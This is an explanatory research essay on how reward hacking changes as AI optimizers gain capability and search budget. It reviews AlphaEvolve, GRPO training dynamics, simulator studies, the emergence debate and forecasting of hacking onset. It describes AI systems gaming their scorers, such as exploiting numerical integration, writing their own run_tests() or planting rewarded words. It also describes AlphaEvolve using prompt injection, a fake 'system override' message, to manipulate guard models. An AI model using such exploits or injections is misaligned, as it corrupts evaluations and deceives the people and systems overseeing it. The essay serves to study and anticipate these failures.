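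New tools and actions can matter even more, because drawing more samples doesn't give an optimizer actions it couldn't already take. For example, a program without write access to the tests can't edit them, however many solutions it samples.

Sometimes, though, a tool only reduces the amount of search needed. Suppose a test has 40 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model that can open the answer key needs one attempt to get a perfect score, while blind guessing would take about 10^24. But if the grader reports the total score after every submission, a simple program without the key can get a perfect score in fewer than 100 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total rises or falls.

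The same applies to the six-step exploit. If the score rises after each correct step and the search keeps its progress, a model with q = 1% needs about 100 attempts per step, or 600 in all, instead of a trillion. More search can therefore substitute for capability when the scorer rewards partial progress, but not when it gives a reward only at the end of a long chain.

### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring programs

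AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on partial progress in this way. A language model rewrites programs, a scoring program rates the results, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied the system to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but it also found flaws in the scoring.

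In the first problem AlphaEvolve was given, the score depended on an integral, which the scoring program approximated numerically. Numerical approximations typically evaluate a function at a limited number of points, so they can be far off when the function varies wildly between those points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every time it eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score.

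In another experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to guess a hidden function. They could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Some phrasings made the model repeat the formula, and the highest-scoring programs came to be those that extracted it fastest. Restricting the replies to "yes" and "no" stopped this, but the model still got many answers wrong.

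The third case was a logic puzzle in which three guards, some of whom lie, know which doors hide $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve's program could ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 against guards who followed the rules. But the guards were cheap language models that misunderstood the strategy's convoluted questions, so it earned only $83 on average.

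AlphaEvolve then tried other wordings. Clearer versions of the honest question earned $93 and $94. A request for an "objective fact-check" earned $96, and asking the guard to answer as the truthful one earned $98. A false report of a system error earned $103. Finally, a message claiming that a system override had suspended the guard's role earned the full $110.

Both search and capability seem to have contributed here. The score rose a little with each wording, so the search could approach the full manipulation gradually. The language model inside AlphaEvolve also identified the guards' comprehension as the bottleneck in its notes and proposed prompt injection, writing text that overrides another model's instructions. A search that changed words at random would have had much more trouble finding that message.

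Georgiev and colleagues also found that scores that change continuously often guide the search better than scores that only count successes. In a problem about cylinders that must touch each other, for example, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting the contacts. Continuous scores also make exploits easier to find, so a developer who smooths a score to help the search find genuine solutions may also help it find flaws in the score.

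A stricter scorer can help against much stronger optimizers too. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but exploitable scorer, which used ordinary computer arithmetic, with a slower one that used exact fractions. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors however capable the optimizer is, but it doesn't help with cases the scorer never checks. In a tiling puzzle, they asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that produced optimal tilings for those sizes, but one of them performed inconsistently on other sizes.

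### Measured exchange rates

Researchers have measured the trade-off between search and capability mostly for correct solutions, not for exploits. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solves.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of math problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

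However, none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem and up to 12 billion parameters. Gemma-2B, with only about 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. A developer who had extrapolated from the Pythia models by size would have expected Gemma-2B to solve no problems.

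Within a model family, the exchange rate looked more regular. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, the curves for different models had similar shapes but started at different points, so switching models had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by a constant. If exploits behaved this way, a developer could test a new model with a few samples, work out the constant, and shift the old model's curve to predict the results with more samples. But this works only if the new model improves every exploit's probability by about the same factor. The six-step example suggests it won't if some exploits take many more steps than others.

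Coverage may describe exploits better than it describes solutions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on math problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. But the accuracy of the methods for choosing a final answer (majority voting and a reward model) barely improved, with the largest gain from 40.50% to 41.41%. A rare correct answer helps only if the scorer rates it highly, which is true of any exploit by definition.

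Search can also succeed without capability when tests are unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. If a wrong solution passes such a test 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong solutions passes. Their results were similar without these problems, so unreliable tests don't explain the overall gain.

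### What the same money buys

Brown and colleagues also compared models using equal amounts of compute. On three of four benchmarks, Llama-3-8B with many samples always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version with fewer samples. On the fourth, CodeContests, the larger model almost always had higher coverage.

On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

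Georgiev and colleagues found a similar dependence on difficulty. On a fairly simple problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. The cheap model was still the better choice, because the expensive one cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. It beat the best published result for a few dollars. On harder problems, the cheap model tended to need even more calls relative to the expensive one. On a geometry problem about Nikodym sets, it never reached the most elaborate constructions.

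More capability didn't always help, though. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones occasionally, perhaps because the cheap models' weaker ideas added variety.

Information can also replace a lot of search. In another experiment on Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's sets were much larger than the smallest known one. Georgiev and colleagues reran the experiment and told the system only that a set of the smaller size was possible. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size. If exploits work the same way, publishing a short description of a flaw could make exploiting it common, even with the same model and search budget.

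### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

RL moves effort from sampling to training, and researchers disagree about whether it adds capability or only makes existing behavior more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with versions trained by RL on automatically checked answers. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

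The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition math problems and then tested it on similar ones.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a separate set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and an RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also checked a small sample of the RL version's answers and found that the base model assigned them high probability. They concluded that RL had shifted the model toward solutions it could already produce.

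This run also gives a rough comparison of training and inference compute. Each training step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so 450 steps took about 460,000 attempts. That many attempts would give the untrained model 256 attempts at each of 1,800 problems. For fewer problems than that, and with a reliable checker, sampling the untrained model uses fewer attempts than training and solves 69% of problems instead of 28%. Training makes better use of compute when there are many more problems, or when nothing can pick out the correct answer afterwards.

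### Replies to Yue and colleagues

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that counting only final answers gives credit for luck. This is a serious concern for tests like the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When the 2025 paper also required correct reasoning, RL helped at every number of attempts.

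A lucky guess exploits a checker that tests only the final answer, so part of the base models' lead at large budgets may come from such guesses. They probably don't explain all of it. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. They also found that base models lead at large budgets in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

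*The Invisible Leash* (2025) agrees that the RL methods of the time mostly did not change which problems a base model could solve. It also cites researchers who think that this pattern holds only where the base model was already well trained, and that RL can add much more elsewhere.

The best explanation for the limit comes from the training procedure. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the update depends on how each compares with the others:

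advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

RL can reinforce a rare success only after sampling produces one. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.4.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way around this. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with RL. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

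Yue and colleagues had already found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions improved its results at every number of attempts. In both cases, the new capability came at least partly from outside the model's own samples.

The limit may not apply to all RL. Yue and colleagues note that RL systems for games such as Go improved far beyond their starting point without a teacher. They think language models differ because there are so many possible texts that useful exploration has to stay near what the model already writes. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which the model acts repeatedly and gets feedback, might remove the limit.

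### What the debate implies for exploits

If ordinary RL mostly amplifies what sampling can find, a developer could look for future exploits by sampling the base model heavily before training. But sampling is unlikely to reveal very rare exploits. Suppose an exploit works on every problem and has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt. A training run with 460,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of finding it, if training did not change the exploit's rate beforehand. For an exploit with a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt, the probability would be about one in 2 million.

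The most dangerous problems in such a run are those the model can't solve honestly. If honest attempts usually succeed and the reward is pass or fail, an exploit gets no more reward than they do. If all the honest attempts fail, the exploit is the only success in its group and receives the entire positive update. The model may therefore learn nothing from a set of very hard problems for a long time, then learn to cheat once one of its attempts finds an exploit.

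### Arguments for sudden breaks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long argued that good behavior in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. He uses the term "unforeseen maximum" for a way of scoring high that the designers never considered. They choose a proxy while picturing the good ways to satisfy it, and a stronger optimizer then finds something that scores higher.

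One of Yudkowsky's examples is a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward an AI for getting better at compressing its sensory data, which Schmidhuber expected to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt very regular data and later reveal the key. The encrypted data look random and can't be compressed until the AI sees the key. They then compress to almost nothing, so each device produces a huge reward. A weak optimizer would not find this plan through small improvements, because building the device earns nothing until the key is revealed.

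Yudkowsky makes a related argument about a change of context. While a system has few options, serving people may be the best way for it to score high. When it becomes smarter or gains new options, a different strategy may become best, even though its objective has not changed. The developer's earlier tests were accurate only for the old set of options.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues more generally in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 essay series, that increases in quantity often bring changes in kind. For example, a small piece of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed together sustains a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt expects machine learning to keep producing changes like this, and therefore uses thought experiments as well as trends to anticipate failures. But Steinhardt also argues that experimental findings often generalize surprisingly far,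 so measurements on weaker systems can still be useful.

### Arguments for early warnings

Paul Christiano expects AI progress to be mostly continuous. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. This suggests that rarer, clumsier or less harmful versions of a severe reward hack will appear first. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before the stakes become extreme.

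Christiano doesn't rule out a sudden failure. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one scenario in which many automated systems fail together after problems have accumulated for a long time. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much useful evidence arrives before such a failure.

### Testing the two expectations

The six-step exploit shows that both expectations can be right about the same curve. Suppose a developer builds models with a 5%, 10%, 20% and then 46% chance of getting each step right, and tests each one 100,000 times. The 5% model will almost certainly never produce the exploit, and the 10% model has about a 10% chance of producing it. The 20% model will produce it about six times, which is the kind of warning that Christiano expects. The 46% model will then produce it about once in every 100 attempts.

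But if the developer goes directly from the 10% model to the 46% model, there is a 90% chance that the exploit appears without warning, at a rate of 1%. The underlying ability improved smoothly in both cases, but the steps between models differed in size relative to the size of the test.

AlphaEvolve fits the continuous view fairly well. Its manipulation of the guards began with harmless rewording and became more deceptive in stages, so someone reading the programs as they were produced could have seen the trend. The similar coverage curves within model families also support this view. The Pythia models' complete failure on CodeContests supports the opposing view, because it gave developers no partial successes from which to predict what a model with different training would do.

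Gao and colleagues compared two model sizes and found that the larger model didn't overoptimize sooner. This would be evidence for continuity if the larger model was a better searcher, but they suggest it may simply have been better at imitating the human demonstrations used to train it. In that case, the experiment didn't test Yudkowsky's argument, which is about better searchers.

New tools are the hardest case for the continuous view. A model that gains write access to its tests can go from never editing them to editing them often, with no model in between. A developer can make the step smaller by adding one permission at a time and testing after each, but results from before a permission was added provide no rate to extrapolate from.

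## Experiments that raise capability in simulated environments

In a simulator, researchers can change one part of an agent's capability at a time, such as the size of its network, how finely it can act or how well it can see. They can also compute the true objective exactly, because they wrote it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of reward hacking, used simulators this way. Jacob Steinhardt, its last author, also expects increases in quantity to bring changes in kind.

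### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulators. In one, an RL agent drives some of the cars on a highway. In another, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules during an epidemic. In the third, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane and shoots at enemies. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. For each simulator, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed version of it, trained agents on the flawed version, and recorded both rewards.

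| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as capability rose? | Was the fall sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health costs too little weight | No | – |
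| Epidemic | Leaves out political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Confuses health risk with cost | Yes | No |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied network size by a factor of 100 or more. Another experiment gave agents finer control in the traffic simulator. Agents that could act more precisely got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the epidemic simulator, the agent got better information through random testing of more of the population. The true reward tended to fall, with no clear effect on the proxy, so a developer watching only the proxy would have missed the decline in both simulators.

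Longer training in Riverraid had a more familiar effect, with the true and proxy rewards both rising at first, and then the true reward falling while the proxy kept rising. Longer training is a larger search budget, not a gain in capability as defined here.

### Why the car stops

In the merging case, the agent controls a car that has to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car before the highway and left it there, because merging slows the many cars already on the road.

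An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can improve while the average commute gets worse. Suppose 40 cars are driving along a 1,000-meter stretch. If the agent's car merges, all 41 cars travel at 20 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 40 speed up to 25 meters per second and take 40 seconds. The stopped car counts as zero, which lowers the average speed by at most 0.6 meters per second, so the average still rises from 20 to 24.4. The average commute also improves until the stopped car has waited 450 seconds. After that, it is longer than if the car had merged, and it keeps growing without limit for as long as the car stands still.

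A car that creeps onto the highway holds up everyone behind it, so creeping could score lower than either merging cleanly or stopping completely. If so, gradual improvements can't lead from merging to stopping, and a better optimizer has to switch directly from one to the other.

The epidemic case is less clearly a failure. The larger network brought in restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the peak level of restrictions low. This was a success by the proxy, which counted health and the economy. The true reward also included political cost, and early restrictions are unpopular when the public sees few signs of infection. Political cost is an omitted attribute of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, but some governments might gladly accept the unpopularity. The size of the drop in true reward depends on the weight that the researchers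 gave to political cost.

In Riverraid, larger agents did better on the true score, although both proxies were flawed. This is probably because most of what a larger network learns, such as how to stay alive and aim, earns reward under both the proxy and the true score. Longer training in the same game did reach the part where the proxy and true rewards disagree, so a good result from a larger network doesn't guarantee one from longer training.

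### How much the design can support

Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, and three of the four sharp drops come from the traffic simulator, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail.

"Sharp" is also a loose term here, because Pan and colleagues set no numerical criterion for a phase transition. A transition appears as a large drop between neighboring sizes on a plot against network size. If those sizes differ by a factor of four, the drop could be a break at one exact size or a steep slope across the whole gap. It could also be luck, because networks of the same size can behave differently from one training run to the next. Separating a threshold from luck takes dozens or hundreds of runs per size, far more than this study had.

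The networks were far smaller than a language model and learned from scratch by trial and error. None of them could have read the reward code or reasoned about what its author had overlooked, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that depend on understanding the scorer.

The merging case shows that the trend among weak agents can point in the wrong direction. A developer who tested only small networks would have found that a higher average speed went with shorter commutes, and would have been wrong to expect the same of larger networks. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, but their two policies differed only fivefold in size. Pan and colleagues concluded that transitions like the one in the merging case make monitoring difficult. As a remedy, they proposed a task in which a monitor has to recognize aberrant policies, rather than a better curve for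 predicting them, and they supplied several baseline detectors.

### Exploits that arrived in stages

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues kept the agents' design fixed and trained them for a very long time. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps they could move and lock in place. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching the objects.

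| Strategy | Approximate total episodes |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb in | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still |

The researchers thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage, and no new stage appeared for about 270 million more episodes. Then the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This works because agents can move themselves even when they are not on the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. OpenAI wrote in its post that the team had not known the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

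The flaw in the physics was present from the first episode, but a developer who stopped at 300 million episodes, nearly three times as long as the ramp defense took, would have reported a stable outcome. A smaller experiment would have missed even more, because agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes (the amount of experience behind each update) never reached the ramp defense. When the surroundings were fixed rather than random, agents went through only two stages instead of six.

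Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Surfing was of little use to the seekers until the hiders learned to lock the ramps, because before then the seekers could carry a ramp to the shelter. Each team's learning changed which strategies helped the other, and the calculations for a fixed exploit with a fixed probability per attempt don't include this effect.

Small changes to the reward also greatly changed how much training agents needed before they learned an exploit. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move and walled them in. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders learned this strategy after about 70 billion samples of experience. Removing a penalty for standing near the walls halved that number, and extending the penalty to the whole episode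 doubled it. The amount of training needed under one version of a reward is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed under another, even when agents eventually learn the same exploit.

Other exploits came from gaps in the simulation. The technology site Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's post, lists hiders that abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box out of it and kept running.

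*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in a reward from flaws in an environment, though it says the boundary is fuzzy. Average speed in the traffic simulator is a flawed reward, which developers would fix by rewarding something else, while box surfing in hide-and-seek is a bug in the environment, which they would fix by changing the physics. Hide-and-seek is also weaker evidence about overoptimization, because a seeker that surfs on a box wins by the stated rules and there was no separate true objective on which its performance could fall.

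### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language model researchers have argued for years about whether sudden changes like these are real. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. They too call this a phase transition.

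For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved abruptly at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, another family of models, improved at 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 stayed at chance up to its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. The much larger PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic architecture, so GPT-3's lack of improvement had not shown that larger models would also fail.

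Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. For example, a model might have the same probability of getting each of a task's 100 steps right, but score a point only if it gets all of them right.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 100 are right | Average number of wrong steps |
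|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily when scored by wrong steps, but when scored by perfect answers it seems to acquire the ability somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99 per-step accuracy. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 0.90 per-step accuracy, a test with 1,000 tasks has a 97% chance of recording no successes, although a developer could measure the per-step accuracy very precisely from the 100,000 individual steps in those tasks.

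Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. If a model's probability for the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade on that question changes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, it improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. Scoring LaMDA's multiple-choice results by the model's probabilities removed the jumps. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

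Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss improved at sizes where the usual scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict where the scores would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the earlier examples of emergence may be artifacts, not that emergence is impossible. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

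### When the true reward itself drops

The choice of metric can't have produced the drop in the merging case, because commute time has no pass/fail threshold. It is the sum of every car's travel time, so a car that waits ten seconds longer adds ten seconds to the total.

The 100-step arithmetic can still apply inside the simulator. Suppose an exploit needs 100 correct actions in a row and lowers the true reward from 100 to 0 when it works. With the accuracies in the table, the average true reward is 99.997, then 99.4, then 63, then just under 10. The reward is on a continuous scale, but its average falls as abruptly as the pass/fail score rises, because the exploit either works completely or has no effect.

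The reply to Wei and colleagues helps with prediction, but the drop is still real. As with the six-step exploit, a developer who knew the steps could foresee the collapse while the true reward was still above 99, whereas one who knew only the true reward would see almost no warning until the collapse.

However, difficult execution does not explain the merging case well, because stopping a car is easy. The harder part was probably learning that stopping increases the reward, since the benefit goes to other cars and arrives later. It is not clear what a developer could have measured in a small network to predict that a larger one would learn this.

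### What a single run per size can hide

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that random variation between training runs can make a capability seem to appear suddenly, an explanation that fits neither side of the dispute. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that couldn't. The share that could do them grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump if one model failed and the next size up succeeded.

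The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure. They also reset the last attention layer and output layer of a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, retrained it each time on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions, and found the same split. When 10% of the data were questions, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time on the same mix.

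One part of the change really was abrupt. No model below a minimum size (three layers in one series) could do the longer sums, but some models at that size could. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

If exploits behave the same way, an apparent phase transition in a plot like those of Pan and colleagues could reflect a gradual change in the odds that a training run finds an exploit. Suppose an exploit lowers the true reward from 100 to 20, and the chance of a run finding it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five network sizes. The average true reward then falls in a straight line from 92 to 28. But with only one run at each size, the results have a 57% chance of showing a single clean drop from 100 to 20, and the size at which it appears depends on luck.

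A developer who can train many small models should therefore record how often models of each size learn the exploit, and extrapolate that rate to larger models. This would have a good chance of working with models above the minimum size needed to learn the exploit, but no chance with models below it, where the rate is zero. Even when it works, it gives only the probability that the one large model a company trains will learn the exploit.

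### Forecasting the jump from inside the network

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at a simple repetition task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly and at a different time for each seed, but earlier on average in larger models.

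They traced these jumps to attention patterns, which control the earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied the new patterns into the last checkpoint before a jump, that checkpoint could do most of the task. The rest of the network was nearly ready before the jump, although this barely showed in the model's answers.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested an early warning for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and raised an alarm when this component passed a fixed strength. Induction emerged a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the training run, and the models acquired it in almost exactly the same order as their alarms. An alarm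 based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The models' gradual early improvement at copying had no relation to when induction emerged (a correlation of −0.03), so extrapolating that improvement could not have predicted the timing.

Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it in new settings. The jump fell within the rule's 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule failed when the learning rate or the batch size was halved, because either change more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the jump, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the jump would be expected near step 5,950.

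The alarm can also be badly wrong. When Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction, the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed the false alarms, but Howe could add that condition only because researchers already understand how induction works.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that similarly finds emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. These forecasts all concern abilities that someone has already named. Before the seekers first surfed on a box, nobody would have known which component to watch.

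## Predicting when reward hacking will start during training

Developers who know of an exploit can plant it in a small RL run, record when it becomes the dominant strategy, and try to predict when it will do so in a larger run.

### How a rare exploit takes over

In GRPO, the model learns only from groups whose attempts differ in reward. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem, every honest attempt fails, and the exploit earns full reward. If 0.1% of attempts use the exploit, only 1.6% of groups contain one, and the model learns nothing from the rest. At a rate of 1%, 15% of groups contain both an exploit and a failure, and at 10% the figure is 81%. Each success makes the exploit more common, which leads to more successes, so growth speeds up. Growth slows again near the end because once 99% of attempts use the exploit, 85% of groups contain nothing else, and the model learns nothing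 from them.

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect produced this pattern on purpose. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward whenever a story contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word, and each run used a different one.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it | Steps if the odds doubled every three steps |
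|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 |

The last column shows the predictions of a simple growth rule that fits the two most common words. A developer who had tested only those words would have expected "Tuesday" to appear in half the stories by about step 28, but at step 100 it was still in only 47.7% of them. The rare words did reach half the stories, or came close, but much later than the rule predicted.

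Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. But waiting for the first example can't explain much of the delay, because with 128 stories per step, a word with a rate of 0.16% should appear about once every five steps. The word's fit with the task may matter more. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story as a "copper key", whereas training on "Tuesday" changed the stories themselves. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and the shares for eight other tracked words shifted by more than five points.

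The starting rates are also uncertain. The three lowest match what one, two and three appearances in 640 stories would give. A single appearance is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the rarest words could be due to chance.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, but the experiments support this only down to a rate of about one in 640. A one-in-a-million hack would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing even once in a run of this length.

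### The difficulty of the honest task

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the hidden word ("silver") and the prompt the same, and changed only how it rewarded the visible task. The task was to write a short text that followed rules such as using no commas. When the model had to follow every rule to earn any reward for the task, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half the outputs at step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, the model had nothing left to improve on the task, and "silver" reached half the outputs at step 47. When the reward was an average over seven rules, which the model could raise gradually, "silver" didn't reach that level until step 77.

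Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible and hidden rewards both influence each update, and the hidden one dominates when the model can't improve on the visible one, either because the task is too hard or because the model has already mastered it. Adding a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", encouraged the hack because it made the visible reward harder to raise.

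It is hard to extrapolate the start of reward hacking to a more capable model. Greater ability could delay the hacking by making an impossible task learnable, or make it start earlier by making a learnable task trivial.

The same prompt can also have opposite effects on models of different sizes. Without a special instruction, "silver" took over at step 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and at step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. With an instruction that allowed the model to "optimize for any scoring patterns", "silver" took over earlier in the smaller model, at step 51, but didn't take over within 100 steps in the larger one.

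### Simulating a run before starting it

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of hacking in a training run before the run started. They define onset as the first training step at which the model hacks in at least half of its attempts. Their data come from 325 runs that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of model, problem order and training settings.

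In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and the flawed scorer gave full reward if that version passed.

SimHack doesn't simulate the network itself. For each problem, it stores the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated training step, it draws random attempts from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities for every problem, roughly as follows:

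new tendencies ∝ α × old tendencies + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem. The term β adds an effect that can come from attempts at other problems. Both depend on the latest sampled attempts, each weighted by its GRPO advantage. For example, if successful hacks on one problem add 0.7 to the log-odds of hacking on another, a hack there becomes about twice as likely relative to an ordinary failure. This can happen even if the model has never hacked on the second problem.

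Deng and colleagues estimated these effects from ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model hacked each problem before RL, then simulated training it 100 times with each of eight recipes. To check the predictions, they trained the larger model ten times with each recipe.

For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The table shows each method's average error.

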